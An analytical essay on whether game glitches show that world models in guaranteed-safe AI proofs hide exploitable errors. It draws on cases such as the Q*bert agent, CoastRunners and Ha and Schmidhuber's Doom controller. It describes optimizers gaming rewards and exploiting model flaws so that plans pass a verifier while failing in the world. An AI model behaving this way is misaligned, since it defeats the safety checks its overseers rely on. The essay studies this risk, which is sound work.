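# Video game glitches as evidence about verified world models

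## Game engines, glitches and world models used for safety proofs

A glitch is unintended behaviour in a video game that a player can trigger, such as a character walking through a wall or a race ending with a time of zero seconds. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) analyses 237 known glitches from just four early Super Mario games.

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for proving mathematically that an AI's actions will not have unacceptable effects. Nobody can prove things about the physical world directly, so the proof refers to a mathematical description of it, called a world model. A video game is also a small world that runs on written rules, and players keep finding things in it that the people who wrote the rules missed. Some people take this as a warning about world models. How far the warning applies depends on how a game computes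 what happens next and what the proposals require of a world model.

### The engine loop

The game engine is the program that computes a game's next state from its present state and the player's inputs. Let *s* stand for everything in the console's memory that matters to play (positions, speeds, the timer, which enemies are alive) and *u* for the buttons the player is holding down. The engine is then a function *F*:

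s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t))

Each application of *F* advances the game by one frame. *Super Mario Bros.*, which Nintendo released for its NES console in 1985, runs at about sixty frames a second. The function is deterministic, so the same state and inputs always give the same next state. *F* also produces the game's random events. The reverse engineer -7 found in *Super Mario Bros. 1 bugs and mechanics explained* that these events depend on a number generator that starts from the same value every time the console powers up.

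A program applies *F* in a loop. In the standard form given in Game Programming Patterns' *Game Loop*, each pass reads the player's input, updates the game by one step and draws the result. The loop never waits for the player. A Kansas State University programming textbook gives the example of Mario's enemies, which keep walking whether or not Mario moves. At sixty frames a second, each pass must finish in about 16 milliseconds or the game slows down. Speed mattered even more on old consoles, where programmers had to optimize aggressively to get games running playably at all, as Forward and colleagues point out.

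The update step is where most of the physics happens, and it usually has an order that looks backwards at first. One might expect the engine to check whether a wall is in the way and only then move the character. Many games move the character first. In *Collision Cleanup*, a thread on a forum for people who write NES software, a member called Tokumaru explained the method to a beginner:

1. Add the character's speed to its position and ignore walls completely. The character may now overlap a wall.
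2. Take the edge of the character that faces the direction of movement, and convert its coordinates from pixels to map blocks. Blocks are 16 pixels wide, so this is a division by 16.
3. Look up each block along that edge in a table of what is solid.
4. If any of them is solid, push the character back out.

The method takes little computation because a character that moved right cannot have hit anything on its left, so the engine can skip those blocks. It also means that in every frame where Mario runs into something, the game's memory briefly holds a state that its designers would call impossible. Normally the engine corrects that state before anyone can see or use it.

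### The wall jump

In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario is supposed to jump only from the ground, but with the right timing he can also jump off the side of a wall in mid-air. This wall jump is possible because the correction comes slightly too late.

The engine records Mario's state as a number in memory, which is 0 when he is standing and has other values when he is jumping, falling or climbing. When the player presses the jump button, the engine starts a jump if this variable is 0, without separately checking that there is a floor. In another glitch, explained by -7, picking up a mushroom or flower in mid-air sets the variable to 0, so for one frame Mario can jump without a floor beneath him. In ordinary play, the collision code sets the variable, and it runs after the jumping and movement code in each frame.

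Now suppose Mario is falling towards a brick wall on his right, moving sideways at a little more than one pixel per frame.

In the first frame, the engine moves Mario a pixel or two into the wall. The collision code runs next, and it checks under his feet before it checks his sides. The wall is a stack of separate blocks, each with its own top. If Mario's feet are within the top five rows of pixels of one of these blocks, the foot check treats this as a landing. It allows a few pixels of overlap because a falling Mario moves several pixels per frame and has usually sunk a little into the floor by the time the check runs. So the engine lines him up with the top of the block, sets his falling speed to zero and writes 0 into the state variable. It then checks his side, finds the wall and starts to push him out, a pixel at a time.

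In the second frame, the jumping code runs before the collision code, so it reads the 0. If the player presses the button now, Mario jumps. If not, the engine keeps pushing him out, detects nothing under his feet and marks him as falling again. According to *Useful Glitches*, a guide for players on speedrun.com, the chance usually lasts one frame and rarely two or more.

Accounts of the glitch differ in small ways. TASVideos, a website where people publish runs that they have programmed frame by frame, lists the required depth as at least one pixel, while -7 gives two. Forward and colleagues, who worked from what they saw on the screen without reading the game's code, attributed the glitch to the jump logic finishing before the motion logic. They filed it under "Incorrect Behavior Order", an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The order of the routines is only part of the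 cause, because the foot check also has to accept the inside of a wall as a floor. Each behavior is sensible alone, but the two together produce the extra jump.

### Speedruns and tool-assisted speedruns

Much of the detailed knowledge of glitches like this one comes from speedrunning, the practice of finishing a game as fast as possible. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025), in *We Call This Controller Skip*, report that the hobby's main website hosts over 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users. Runners compete in categories such as "any%", which allows any method of reaching the end, including glitches. Other categories forbid glitches or require the player to collect everything. In a tool-assisted speedrun, software replays inputs that somebody has written in advance, frame by frame. TASVideos compares the file of inputs to the paper roll of a player piano. The person writing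 the file works in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer, and can advance the game by a single frame, read any value in its memory, or save the state and return to it after a mistake. Replaying the file works only if the engine is deterministic, since otherwise the same inputs would produce a different run each time. The resulting play is superhumanly precise, but Cook and colleagues stress that people work out these runs by hand, without AI search. Human players have since performed some tricks in *Super Mario Bros.* that runners first thought only software could do.

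### Guaranteed-safe AI

The design that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if an AI's output were carried out. Like *F*, it takes a situation and an action and returns what comes next, though it will often return a range of possibilities or a probability distribution where a game engine returns a single state. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In the paper, specifications range from narrow ones, such as for a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, to one that encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds whether the AI's output meets the specification relative to the world model.

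Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about inputs and outputs, such as that a program never prints a certain word. Harm depends on what happens after the output, so to prove anything about harm, the verifier needs a world model that describes how outputs lead to outcomes.

The paper's self-driving car example shows how the components fit together. The specification is a ranked set of rules about lawful driving and avoiding harm. The world model is a set of driving scenarios, with formal models of the car's own parts, other road users, the road layout and the weather. Engineers would write some of the world model by hand and have a machine learn the rest from data. The AI system can be a collection of neural networks, and the design does not require anyone to understand them in detail. The verifier has to show that the car follows the rules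 in the modelled scenarios whatever the networks do. Runtime monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road, and a backup system with a smaller specification takes over when they do not.

The verifier's answer can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the AI system, call it π, satisfies the specification φ in every course of events that the model *M* allows. A weaker one is a bound on probability:

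P_M(π violates φ) ≤ p

The subscript *M* is easy to overlook but important, because both the proof and the probability are about the model. If *M* contains no black ice, a proof that the car stays in its lane is still valid on an icy morning, but the car may slide off the road. The paper's definition makes this explicit by describing a guarantee "with respect to the world model". Under the same definition, the model should therefore cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to come with an account of where it applies and how uncertain it is, in a form that people can audit.

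### Levels of world model

The paper ranks ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The ranking refers to probabilistic causal models, which describe what influences what and with what probabilities, and to probabilistic programs, which express such models as code.

| Level | What serves as the world model | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way the system works | – |
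| 1 | A trained black-box simulator of the world | – |
| 2 | A machine-learned model that generates probabilistic causal models; people can test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed | Bayesian methods that learn a probability distribution over theories from data |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Probabilistic programs that a large language model writes and experts then check |
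| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Models that engineers derive from physics in stages, much as science treats fluids as molecules and molecules as atoms |
| 5 | Nothing; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Sensors inside a larger system |

Some of the paper's examples do not fit a single level. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how much they are checked afterwards. The paper places the models that engineers already write by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars at level 4 or 5. By its own definitions, most of these would seem to belong at level 3, because writing down the equations for an aircraft does not prove that they follow from fundamental physics.

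One system can also combine world models of different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues expect strong models of the engineered parts and weaker ones of anything social. For people, they suggest a model that lists a set of things a person might do without predicting which one they will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for each.

### Two meanings of "verified world model"

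The phrase "verified world model" can mean two things, and people who use it do not always say which.

A "verified world model" can mean a model against which somebody has verified a plan, as happens at levels 1 to 3. The verifier takes the model as given and proves something about the AI's output. The model may have passed tests, or experts may have reviewed it line by line, but there is no proof that it is right.

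Or it can mean a model that somebody has itself proved correct in a certain sense. Only level 4 asks for this. (Level 5 has no model to verify.) The sense in question is that of a sound abstraction, which the paper defines in a footnote. Let *X* be the set of real states and *f* the real dynamics, which take each state to a probability distribution over next states. Let *A* be a set of simpler, abstract states with its own dynamics *g*, and let *a* be the relation that says which abstract states describe a given real one. The abstraction is sound if

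f ; a ⪯ a ; g

where the semicolon means "and then". On the left, the real system takes a step and someone then describes the result in the model's terms. On the right, someone describes the starting state first and the model takes the step. The condition says that the right-hand route must cover everything the left-hand route can produce. Suppose a model of a car records only which metre of road the car is in, and the real car can get from metre 7 to metre 8 or 9 in one step. A model in which it always arrives in metre 8 is unsound. A model that allows 8, 9 or 10 is sound, if a bit vague; it is a sound overapproximation, allowing everything the real system can do and possibly more.

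Even a level 4 proof assumes, without proof, that the physics is right. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the best current theories seem completely accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They call the approach very ambitious and list the amount of computation it needs among its main obstacles.

People who cite glitches to argue that a verified world model might still be wrong are making an obvious point under the first meaning, where nobody has proved anything about the model. Under the second meaning, they are making a much stronger claim, and they have to point to a flaw in the physics, in the proof, or in the assumption that the system stays within the domain.

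Game engines and the world models in these proposals differ in four ways that bear on the comparison:

| Difference | Game engine | World model for a safety proof |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Time moves in frames; positions take a finite number of values | Describes physical processes in continuous time and space, though the model itself may be discrete |
| Closed | The program contains the whole game world; the player acts on it through the controller | Describes part of a larger world, in which people, weather and other outside influences act |
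| Unverified | Its makers test it, without proving that it meets a specification | The verifier proves something about plans relative to the model; at level 4 there is also a proof about the model |
| Built for speed | Has to finish each update within a few milliseconds, and only has to look plausible | Has to predict outcomes well enough to support a guarantee, at a cost that verification can bear |

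## The argument from glitches and the conclusions it is meant to support

### Speedruns as a picture of strong optimization

On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Jay Bailey recommended speedruns to people who understand the idea of artificial general intelligence but underrate what strong optimization can do. Bailey thought that the more convoluted glitches give a feel for what such optimization can do, even at human or slightly superhuman level. One example is a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario 64* that uses quirks in the code to reduce the number of times the jump button is pressed. Another example uses the console's hardware, outside the game, to make an already strange glitch more reliable.

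Bailey distinguishes "bug-free" programs from "secure" ones. A program is bug-free if nothing goes wrong in normal operation, and secure if nothing goes wrong even when somebody deliberately pushes it into the narrow states where errors occur. In terms of the engine function *F*, a bug-free program works correctly in the states that ordinary players visit, while a secure one works correctly in every state that any sequence of inputs can reach, which is a vastly larger set. An NES controller has eight buttons, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations per frame, so one second of play (60 frames) allows 256⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁴, input sequences. Many of these lead to the same state, but no team of testers could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

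One reader replied that the glitches are amusing but depend on knowledge from outside the game. The makers of tool-assisted speedruns have such knowledge, and Bailey suspected that the maker of the *Super Mario 64* run knew the code better than the game's developers did. An AI acting in the physical world has no comparable outside knowledge of physics, unless the world is a simulation.

The objection is weaker when applied to world models than when applied to the world itself, because people or machines have written the models down and an AI may well be able to read them. At some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a language model writes the world model.

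Another reader answered the objection by noting that evolutionary algorithms and deep reinforcement learning, which improve a program by trial and error, are famous for finding exploits from inside the game without any model of how it works. The reader also cited chess endgame databases, but these are a weaker test than evolutionary algorithms. They show only that exhaustive search finds surprising moves, all of which are legal and reveal no fault in the rules of chess.

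### The Q*bert agent

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube by landing on it and avoiding enemies such as a snake called Coily. It was one of eight Atari games on which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tried out a very simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. The player was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. It received four recent frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chose a joystick move. Training repeated four steps:

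1. Make 798 copies of the network and change each one slightly at random.
2. Let every copy play one game and record its score.
3. Average the changes in the 50 best copies, giving more weight to the better ones.
4. Apply that average to the network and start again.

The agent had no access to the code or the console's memory, and the score was its only training signal. The researchers trained three networks for each game, each for ten hours on 400 processors, and tested each network by having it play the game 30 times from slightly different starts.

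The three *Q\*bert* networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The best one had found a bug. It completes the first level and then hops about, seemingly at random. The platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out, without the game advancing to the next level. The previous record for a program was around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). But the network could not trigger the bug reliably, and it scored low in 22 of its 30 test games.

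The researchers also saw an agent repeatedly jump off the pyramid with an enemy close behind, so that the enemy followed and died. In the original paper, the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points to win it back, which would make the trick a clever use of the scoring rules. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later wrote that the game fails to count the lost life, which would make it a glitch. The Atari Compendium, a reference site for players, supports the later account. It lists jumping without losing a life as a bug and credits a player with it.

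The blinking bug may not have been as new as the press coverage suggested. Lehman and colleagues call it previously unknown, even to the game's original developers. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, told BBC News that the behaviour didn't look right, but he also said he wasn't familiar with the Atari version's code. In a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), one member suspected a faulty emulator, while another remembered seeing the blinking once on a real console but didn't know what had caused it.

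Two years later a member called ChildOfCv offered an explanation in the same thread. The timer that ends the level sits in memory right after a list of the enemies' horizontal positions. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once, and if he does so near the bottom of the pyramid, he lands on a row that does not exist. The game then keeps writing his position over the timer, so the timer never reaches zero. ChildOfCv had not reproduced this and called it a theory.

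Whatever the cause, the agent found the bug from pixels and scores alone, so exploits do not always need knowledge from outside the game. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues report bugs in only one of their eight games. In another, *Seaquest*, most of their agents dived to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right and ran out of oxygen. These results do not support the stronger claim that every system ever trained by reinforcement learning found and exploited glitches, which is the premise of *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a post proposing software that would detect glitches in any game.

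### Simulators that tried to be right

Researchers' simulators are a closer match for world models than games are, because a game only has to look plausible, while the simulators are meant to behave at least roughly like the real thing. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolutionary processes in software, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

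Many of these stories are about a badly chosen goal. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, rewarded them for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. The simulated physics worked correctly, and in guaranteed-safe AI the corresponding mistake would be in the safety specification. The stories relevant to world models are those in which the simulator computed something false.

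Sims had some of those too. His simulator calculated motion in steps, using a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but built up errors at high ones. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the longer steps, their undersides sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the force that pushed them out sent them vibrating across the floor. The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* starts with the same kind of late collision correction.

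In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero. Zero force counted as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which earned a perfect score.

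The case nearest to a world model comes from William Punch, who worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a model of the forces between atoms that Lehman and colleagues describe as "well-vetted". The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model and tried again, but the new results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A scientific model that specialists trusted had failed as soon as it was searched for extreme values.

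None of these searches involved understanding what the simulator was meant to represent. The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* suggests that this can be an advantage. People who know that a wall is a wall tend not to try walking through it, whereas nothing stops an optimizer without that concept from trying. The collection does not show how often such things happen, because its organizers were choosing what they called a "greatest hits" and people do not submit stories about simulators that worked.

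### A failure of abstraction

An obvious objection is that these glitches are software bugs, and the physical world has none. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, considers this objection using the example of a simulated robot that was learning to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The post argues that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction that can be exploited by the agent". Whoever set the task had made false assumptions about the simulated physics.

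The same can happen without a simulator. Suppose designers build an AI to optimize traffic and assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. A sufficiently clever agent might find one and use it. The designers probably never noticed they were making this assumption, and Krakovna and colleagues expect such oversights to become more common as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

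This step extends the comparison with games to any world model that leaves something out, even one with no programming mistakes. But "some assumption will be false somewhere" is a much vaguer warning than "objects will pass through walls". The traffic system is also a hypothetical example, and it still depends on a software flaw.

### The argument in steps

Bailey's post is about AI in general and does not mention safety proofs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the connection to guaranteed-safe AI in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, with the objection that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Glitches then come in as evidence of how hard that is. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

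1. A game engine describes a small world completely, and its makers tested it before they released it.
2. Engines nevertheless contain errors that their makers did not know about.
3. People and programs that search hard for high scores or fast times find such errors, including some that ordinary players miss for decades.
4. The errors have a cause that engines share with complex models in general: simplifying assumptions fail in situations that nobody thought of.
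5. A world model for a safety proof is also a complex model, and an AI that looks for high-scoring plans which will pass the verifier is searching it.
6. So the world model will contain errors unknown to its makers, the AI will find some of them, and a plan with a valid proof may still do harm.

There is plenty of evidence for steps 2 and 3. Step 4 is where the argument could fail, because glitches might instead come from something peculiar to games. Step 6 is also looser than it looks, and people who cite glitches can have any of six conclusions in mind:

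- Existence: complex world models contain errors that their makers do not know about.
- Search: optimizers find errors that ordinary use does not reveal.
- Testing: passing ordinary tests says little about how a model will hold up under search.
- Kinds: the errors in world models will resemble the errors in games.
- Frequency: errors will be as common in world models as in games, and as easy to find.
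- Severity: one small error can overturn everything that somebody has proved with the model.

The conclusions are independent enough that a person could accept some and reject others. Dalrymple and colleagues accept something very close to the testing conclusion for AI systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They see this as a reason to want proofs. Critics can answer that the world model needs checking too, and that where no proof covers the model, the checking consists of tests and expert review.

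The conclusion about frequency has the least evidence so far. Lehman and colleagues collected striking cases, and a total such as 237 known glitches in four Mario games does not show how much searching it took to find them.

### What makes an argument from analogy good

All six conclusions rest on an analogy between game engines and world models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives philosophers' standard vocabulary for assessing analogies, which goes back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the known similarities between two things, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the better-known thing that the other may or may not share. For game engines and world models, the positive analogy includes the basic design they share, and the negative analogy includes the four differences already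 described. Undiscovered errors that an optimizer can exploit belong to the neutral analogy, because games have them and world models may or may not.

The strength of an analogy depends on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, so it can't be measured by counting similarities and subtracting differences. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons, and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. More similarities of that sort would add little support unless they had something to do with life.

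Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, dealt with this in the 1960s by requiring that the shared features be causally connected to the feature the argument carries over, and that the two things not differ in any essential property. She also required similarities that people can observe before they have a theory, which would rule out most analogies in mathematics. The encyclopedia also finds her causal condition too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and correctly predicted from them that pointed metal would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. The encyclopedia also objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion, because a difference that ruins one inference can be irrelevant to another.

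Paul Bartha's 2010 account sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. In the better-known case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature in question. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the other case, with no critical difference preventing it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this suggestion, Bartha would take a proof of the result about rectangles, list what it uses, and check whether any of it is known to fail in three dimensions. Boxes have more corners than rectangles, but this matters only if the proof depends on the number of corners.

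John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can do this and thinks the strength of each analogy depends on facts specific to its subject. For glitches, the two views lead to much the same practice, since both require finding out what caused the glitches.

The strength of the conclusion also matters. Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation, while others are meant to show how probable it is. The conclusions about existence and search can be useful warnings even if the analogy shows only that they deserve investigation. The conclusion about frequency concerns an amount, so it needs an analogy close enough to support a numerical estimate.

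For glitches, the connection that Bartha asks for is the mechanism that produced them. A difference between game engines and world models therefore matters to any of the six conclusions only if it affects the mechanism that produced the glitches cited for that conclusion. Even if no difference affects that mechanism, the conclusion still requires a reason to think that the mechanism operates in world models.

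The wall jump depends on a quick foot check that tolerates a few pixels of overlap. A world model that did not have to finish each update in 16 milliseconds could check more carefully, so the wall jump is poor evidence that such a model would contain errors of the same kind. Lehman and colleagues trace the carbon model's error to an edge case that the physicists had not thought to exclude, and nothing suggests that the physicists omitted the check to save time. The fact that games have to run at sixty frames a second is therefore no objection to citing the carbon model for the existence conclusion.

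## Breaking a designer's rules and mispredicting the world are different errors

In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario can gain height by jumping off the side of a wall, which Nintendo's designers did not intend. The engine function *F* determines Mario's position, so its output cannot be wrong about where he is, and no fact outside the game contradicts it. A glitch therefore conflicts only with the designers' intentions.

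A world model *M* can be wrong about the world even if its equations are exactly the ones its designers intended. For example, *M* is wrong if it predicts that a car will hold the road on a bend and the car slides off. A plan that depends on this error succeeds in the model but may well fail on the road.

The difference matters when somebody acts on the error. A speedrunner who finds a wall jump can use it in every later race, because the race runs on the same code. An optimizer that exploits a flaw in a world model has found a plan that works in the model but not in the real world. This would be true even if engineers wrote the world model like a game, with frames, whole-number positions and a 16-millisecond deadline for each frame.

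This difference limits what the 237 Mario glitches can show. They are evidence that programs can behave in ways their programmers didn't intend. A world model is also a program, and its programmers intend it to match the world, so a coding mistake can make it mispredict. But a model can also be wrong about the world when its code does exactly what its programmers intended, and game glitches are no evidence about how often that happens.

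### A trick that worked only in the emulator

An emulator is a closer match to a world model than a game engine is, because it models a console and can be wrong about how that console behaves.

*Submission #4310* (morningpee, 2014) is a tool-assisted run of *Seaquest*, an Atari 2600 submarine game, made to reach the maximum score of 999,999 as fast as possible. Normally, when the player's submarine touches an enemy submarine, the enemy vanishes at once and the player's submarine vanishes 35 frames later. The player VELHO had discovered that if the two collide in a particular way, the enemy stays. The countdown for the player's submarine then never finishes, and the game awards points for every frame of contact.

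The award is 10 + 10*x* points per frame on level *x*, up to level 8. Each level takes about 747.5 frames to complete, so morningpee had to decide how many levels to play before starting the trick, and estimated the total number of frames as

y = 130 + 747.5x + 999,999 / (10 + 10x)

Level 8 is the best choice, at 90 points per frame. The inputs last 1 minute 39.80 seconds. The submarine then sits against its enemy for about three minutes while the score climbs.

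None of this works on a real Atari. Lobsterzelda (2021) explains in *Submission #7064* that the submarine has to get a certain distance inside the enemy before the game registers the collision. An early version of the emulator BizHawk let the submarine get a few pixels further in than the console does. Lobsterzelda's run avoids the trick, plays through 90 levels and takes 17 minutes 2 seconds. It replaced the older run because TASVideos bans techniques that work only because of an emulator bug, and prefers a slower run without the bug to a faster one with it.

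morningpee's arithmetic was a sensible piece of optimization inside a wrong model. The emulator's error was only a few pixels wide, and ordinary players could have used the emulator for years without noticing it, but it was worth a great deal to somebody looking for points. This makes *Seaquest* better evidence for the search conclusion than any glitch in the game itself would be, because here the search found a real misprediction. Alyosha, in *Impossible TASes*, recalls that people assumed the run was correct for three years. Alyosha, who programs emulators and traced the fault, says that people generally look no further once a run "looks right".

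Console verification checks whether a glitch found in an emulator also works on a real console, by using a device to feed the console the run's inputs. TASVideos gives this check as the main reason for replaying runs on hardware, though it does not require it. Many runs have passed, on machines from the Atari 2600 to the Nintendo 64, and TASVideos takes this as proof that their glitches are possible in the real games. So an emulator can be accurate enough to predict even behaviour that a game's designers never imagined, under inputs that somebody optimized frame by frame. The tested runs are not a random sample, so their passes and failures cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

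Emulator programmers have learned things from failures that they did not learn from their tests. In *Console De-Verified*, Alyosha started a list of runs that fail on consoles, partly because these runs tend to expose unexpected hardware edge cases that the usual test programs do not cover.

A trick can be real even if a plan that uses it fails. One glitch in *Mega Man* requires the console to interrupt the game between two particular instructions. In an older emulator the interrupt arrived at the right moment, but in BizHawk it came two instructions too early, and Alyosha suspected that the glitch might be impossible. Alyosha later found another setup that worked in both BizHawk and a second, more accurate emulator. The glitch therefore seems to be part of the game, even though the old inputs relied on a timing error.

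### False benefit and missed harm

For a safety proof, it matters which way a model is wrong. A false benefit is a gain that the model predicts and the world does not deliver. If V_M(p) is the value of plan *p* according to the model and V_W(p) is its value in the world, then

V_M(p) > V_W(p)

and whoever carries out the plan is disappointed, as anyone would be who tried morningpee's inputs on an Atari.

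A missed harm is a violation of the safety specification φ that the model *M* leaves out. The plan satisfies φ in every course of events that *M* allows but violates it in the world, so the verifier can work without error and still approve the plan.

Alyosha's list includes an example from *The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons*. In the emulator, the hero Link collects a key and walks over a pit. On the console, the same inputs make him fall in. If the specification had been that Link must never fall into a pit, a verifier using the emulator as its world model would have passed this run. Alyosha attributed the failure to memory that the game reads before setting it, together with a wrong value in the save memory. So the emulator may have modeled walking and falling correctly but started from the wrong state. A proof about a physical system also depends on the starting state, unless the model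 allows for a range of starting states.

Models can also wrongly predict failure. In a run of *Daiku no Gen-san*, the character fails to finish a level in the emulator but finishes it on the console. A verifier that used the emulator as its model would reject a good plan, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

Only a missed harm breaks a safety guarantee. An AI whose plans constantly fail to deliver the benefits it predicted may be useless, but it can still be safe. Depending on the specification, one flaw can cause both errors at once. A delivery plan that wrongly assumes a bridge is open produces a false benefit if the van has to turn back, and a missed harm if the van drives into the river.

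A wrong objective is a third kind of error. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

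A perfect model of *CoastRunners* would have predicted the circling, the fire and the score. The fault was in the objective the researchers set, which a better world model cannot correct. One way to distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong prediction is to try the plan in the real environment. The boat's trick still works in the real game, whereas the *Seaquest* trick stops working. Similarly, Karl Sims's tall creatures would fall over in reality too, but his twitching swimmers would not get far in real water.

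### Searching a learned model

The best-known experiment on exploiting a learned world model also uses a video game, but there the game serves as the world being modeled. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network to imitate part of the shooting game *Doom* and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation.

In the task, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. The researchers proceeded as follows:

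1. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random.
2. They trained one network to compress each frame of the picture into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network, the world model, to predict the next 64 numbers from the present ones and the player's action, along with whether the player dies.
4. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that survived as long as possible inside the world model. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, against about 1.7 million in the world model.
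5. They put the controller into the real game.

In early experiments, the controller learned to stop the monsters from shooting by moving in a certain way. When a fireball began to form, the controller could put it out by moving, which a player can't do in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that the controller also had access to the world model's internal state, which they compared to giving a player access to all the memory of a game engine. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns have the same access.

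The researchers' remedy was to make the model less predictable. Its output is a probability distribution with several peaks, which can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each draw from that distribution. They trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each in the real game 100 times:

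| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, a player moving at random scored 210 ± 108, and the best earlier program on the public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58.

At the lowest temperature, the controller looked almost perfect in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the actual game. If the specification had required the player to survive for 750 steps, the error would have been a missed harm as well as a false benefit, because the score in this task is how long the player survives.

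But the top row is weaker evidence about search than it looks. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the draws never reach the peak where fireballs form. Any controller would get a high score there without searching for the error. Putting out fireballs is the better example of exploitation, but the paper does not report how many points that trick was worth.

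At 1.15 the controller instead did better in the game than in the model. The extra randomness made the model less realistic but better for training. A model in which fireballs swerve at random is harder to exploit, but it may still leave out something that the real *Doom* monsters do.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this story under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The world model in the story is old and was trained only on random play, so it is weak evidence of how easily an optimizer could exploit a current one. More recent experiments have had mixed results.

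Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation and found little. Their agent simulates a few short action sequences in a learned model, adjusts each one to raise its predicted return, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from what it observes. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. The researchers suggest that the short horizon left little time for errors to build up and that replanning at every step corrected some of them.

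That result comes from one task and a light search. In this version the agent queried its model 75 times per step, while an older planner in the same comparison used 120,000 queries. In other tests, Spieler and Behnke found that looking further ahead sometimes made performance worse, which they think may be due to errors in the model. The average difference can also be small even if the model is badly wrong about a few plans, and a safety proof has to account for those plans.

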